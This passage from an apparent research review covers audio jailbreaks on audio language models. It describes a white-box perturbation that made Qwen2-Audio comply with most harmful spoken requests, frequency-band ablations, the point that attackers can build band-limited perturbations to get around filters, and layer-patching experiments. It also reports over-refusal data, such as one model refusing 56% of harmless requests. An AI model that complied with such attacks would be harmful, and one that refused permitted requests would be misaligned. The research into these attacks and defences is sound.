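The defences had little effect on speed. The guard took about 0.14 seconds per request and saved time when it blocked one, because the model then didn't have to answer. For requests that all ten models answered, the average time rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds with the guard and fell to 4.5 seconds with the written instruction. The 4.5-second average isn't very reliable, because all ten models answered only two of the 200 requests with the instruction, compared with 23 without a defence.

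Refusals of harmless requests also matter when comparing models, because a model that refused nearly everything would look safe if researchers measured only the success of attacks. Without a defence, MOSS-Audio-4B complied with only 5% of harmful requests, averaged over the attacks and the unaltered requests, but it refused 56% of harmless ones. Voxtral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, complied with 54% of harmful requests and refused 1% of harmless ones. Caution does not fully explain low compliance, since DeSTA2.5-Audio complied with 10% of harmful requests while refusing only 18% of harmless ones.

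Feng and colleagues also review defences that they did not test. Some developers add random noise to the audio, or a sound designed to trigger the model's refusals. Others shift the model's internal activations towards refusal as it runs, or use adversarial training. Feng and colleagues call for testing such defences against adaptive attacks.

### Which frequencies carry the effect

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied hidden instructions, examined how an adversarial perturbation affects Qwen2-Audio. They used an existing white-box attack that adds a perturbation to a spoken harmful request, changing each sample by at most 1% of full scale. In a clip that peaks at 10,000, a perturbation at that limit peaks about 30 dB below the speech, close to the average for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

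The perturbation raised the rate of harmful compliance on 520 requests from 0.8% to 76.7%, as measured by a language model used as a judge. One of the researchers labelled 120 of the answers produced under attack without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge had missed 13 of 99 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless ones. If $r$ is the true rate, the judge's expected rate is $0.869r+0.095(1-r)$, and setting this equal to 0.767 gives $r\approx0.87$. However, on a sample of 50 requests, the rate was 64% with a stricter judge and 76% with the original, so the true rate remains uncertain.

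Chen and colleagues tested which frequencies mattered by dividing the perturbation into eight frequency bands. They removed one band at a time, leaving the speech unchanged, and ran the model again. Without the highest band, the success rate fell to 5.4%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the attack depends on high frequencies, because the higher bands were wider and held more of the perturbation's energy. Ranking the bands by energy gave almost the same order as ranking them by importance, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

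When the researchers instead divided the spectrum into eight bands with equal energy, removing any one of them reduced the success rate to between 7% and 16%. The attack therefore depended on the whole spectrum. When they used 16 bands, removing a narrow band just below 8,000 Hz had the largest effect, but they had no matching control for that test and did not draw a conclusion from it.

They also turned down the whole perturbation to remove as much energy as each band had contained, and the success rate stayed at 75% to 79%. This is only weak evidence that losing a band matters more than losing energy, because the two changes differ in size. Removing a band with an eighth of the energy changes the perturbation by $\sqrt{1/8}$, or 35% of its Euclidean norm, while turning everything down to lose the same energy changes it by only $1-\sqrt{7/8}$, or 6.5%. A fairer control removed the same energy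 and the same number of frequency components, but scattered them across the spectrum. This weakened the attack less than removing a continuous band did, especially at low frequencies, so the arrangement of the missing components matters too.

A finished perturbation needs nearly all its parts, but an attacker can make a new one that uses fewer frequencies. In a trial with 20 requests, perturbations restricted to random sets of about half the frequency components succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the full spectrum. Perturbations restricted to a single band succeeded 0% of the time in one band and 25% in the other. A filter that defeats an existing perturbation may therefore fail against an attacker who plans for it. A real filter would also remove part of the speech, which these experiments left intact.

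The perturbations did not transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction. LLaMA-Omni already complied with 41% of the unaltered harmful requests, so any further effect was hard to measure.

### Which layers carry the effect

Qwen2-Audio's language model has 32 layers, each of which updates the previous layer's vectors. At each layer, Chen and colleagues measured how far removing a band moved the vectors for the sound, and whether larger movements were associated with failed attacks. After they adjusted for the request and the band's energy, the coefficient for this association rose from 0.63 at the language model's input to 0.93 near its last layer (95% interval for the increase, 0.11 to 0.51). An association can grow this way even if the later layers don't cause the harmful answer.

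To test for causation, the researchers took 12 requests for which removing a band had stopped the attack. They then replaced the audio vectors with those from the successful attack, one layer at a time. This restored the attack in 83% of cases at the language model's input, 33% at layer 12 and none from layer 18 onwards. A control band gave a similar pattern.

These results don't show that the early layers are responsible, because replacing the sound's vectors at layer 18 may come too late to change the answer. By then, the vectors for the text after the sound have already drawn on the sound's original vectors in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not identify a layer that causes the effect, and suggest replacing the vectors at several layers together.
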